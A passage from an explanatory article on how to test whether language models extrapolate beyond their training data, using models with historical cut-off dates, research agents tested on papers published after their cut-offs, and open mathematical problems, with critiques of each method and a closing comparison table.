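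The surprise check also has a weakness, as *Lüshi-1840* (2026) shows with models of classical Chinese. Its developers took histories compiled after their cut-off of 1840 and measured how surprising each year's events were, relative to a modern model. Surprise rose for the later years, but it also rose for models without that cut-off, including by about 9 per cent for a GPT-2 model whose training collection contained the test text. Later events may simply involve less familiar names and wording. A clean cut-off should produce a rise in surprise, but such a rise does not prove that a model has one. Punctuation also affected the scores, so the developers converted the test text to the conventions of their training data.

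#### Deriving later physics

One project tries to get GPT-1900, a language model trained mainly on text from before 1900, to reason its way towards modern physics. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers. The model received observations that physics before 1900 could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay, and had to work out why the old theories failed. This version scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later one did better.

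The score is poor evidence that the model extrapolated beyond 1900. The version seems to start from the standard GPT-1900 model, whose data include some text from after 1900, according to the description of *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. The developer built a separate series without that text. The score also comes from the training step with the highest evaluation result, so chance may have raised it.

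Even if the training text contains no later physics, the model gets some help from it through the set-up. Whoever chose the observations knew which ones mattered, whereas physicists in 1900 had to pick them out from many other puzzles. If the rewards depended on agreement with the modern explanation, they also gave the model information about it. A fairer test would fix the observations, the scoring and the checkpoint in advance, and use only questions that played no part in the reinforcement learning.

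#### Recent papers as a boundary

Researchers can also test extrapolation in ordinary models by using their training cut-off dates. *InquiTree* (2026) compares how AI research agents do on scientific papers published before and after the agents' cut-off dates. It reports that the agents "falter" on the newer papers, and concludes that they retrieve and combine existing knowledge well but cannot yet extrapolate reliably enough to drive research on their own.

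The comparison does not fully support the conclusion. The test pool had 30 papers, and some of the cut-off dates were estimates. Newer papers could be harder for reasons unrelated to memory, and a paper published after the cut-off may still use familiar methods. Testing models with different cut-offs on the same papers would help separate memory from difficulty, because accuracy should fall at each model's own cut-off if memory is the cause, but at the same papers for every model if the newer papers are harder. At least one of the models, DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, was also old by the time of the study.

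### Open problems in mathematics

Open problems are useful for testing systems whose training data are secret, because there is no published solution for a model to copy. For example, a system might attempt 50 open problems with a fixed computing budget and solve two.

Two solutions would show that the system can sometimes solve a problem without having seen the answer, provided that no overlooked paper contained it. They would not show that it can do so reliably, since it failed on the other 48. A larger budget might produce more solutions, so those failures would not establish the limit of its abilities. Mathematicians have not solved the remaining problems either, so a low score does not indicate a flaw the way a low score on 40-digit sums would.

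If a developer publishes a model's proofs without listing its failed attempts, readers cannot calculate the model's success rate. The proofs could also contain errors, unless they are written in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. A Lean proof shows that a formal statement is true, but people still have to judge whether that statement matches the original question and whether the result is new.

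#### New solutions from known methods

A model that solves a previously unsolved problem cannot have copied the solution, but it may have combined known methods in a new way. Suppose the solution uses a theorem about networks and an inequality from probability theory. Both are in textbooks, but nobody has used them together on this problem. The solution is outside the training range if the range means the combinations of methods that occur in the text, but inside it if the range means the individual methods.

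A model that is good at combining existing methods should solve more problems that can be solved this way, especially where the right combination is hard for people to find. Its success gives less reason to expect that it could solve a problem that needs an entirely new method.

A sceptic would go too far by counting any chain of familiar steps as mere recombination, because every proof is a chain of accepted steps and no mathematician would ever have extrapolated by that standard. As in the earlier disputes about words, the sceptic must set the boundary before the model produces its proof, by naming a method that would count as new. Someone would then have to search the training text for that method, which outsiders can't do if the text is secret. Developers could run a cleaner test by training a model on text from which they had removed every use of a known method. If the model reinvented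 the method, recall could not be the explanation.

### The boundary in each test

None of these results depends on the shape of a loss curve. Yang and colleagues' two models were equally accurate inside the range but differed widely in accuracy outside it. The checks on models with a cut-off date use a form of loss, but they measure it after training and compare it across texts about different years. Open problems test what a finished system can do.

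The tests also differ in how their inputs fall outside the training data. Some use sequences twice the training length, which is like giving a dose above the largest on record in the earlier drug example. Others use a new pair of familiar operations, which is like giving a patient both drugs when nobody in the records had taken both.

| Test | What is outside the range | What can still be inside it |
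|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Tan and colleagues, missing pair | the combination of operations | each operation |
| Zhao, Tan and colleagues, new lengths | the length of the string | the letters and the operations |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | the length of the sequence | every pairing of a running total with a next number |
| Yang and colleagues | the length of the working or the depth of nesting | most of the subproblems |
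| Models with a cut-off date | later events and discoveries, if nothing leaked | the language and the earlier science |
| Open mathematical problems | the solution, if nobody had published it | possibly every method in it |
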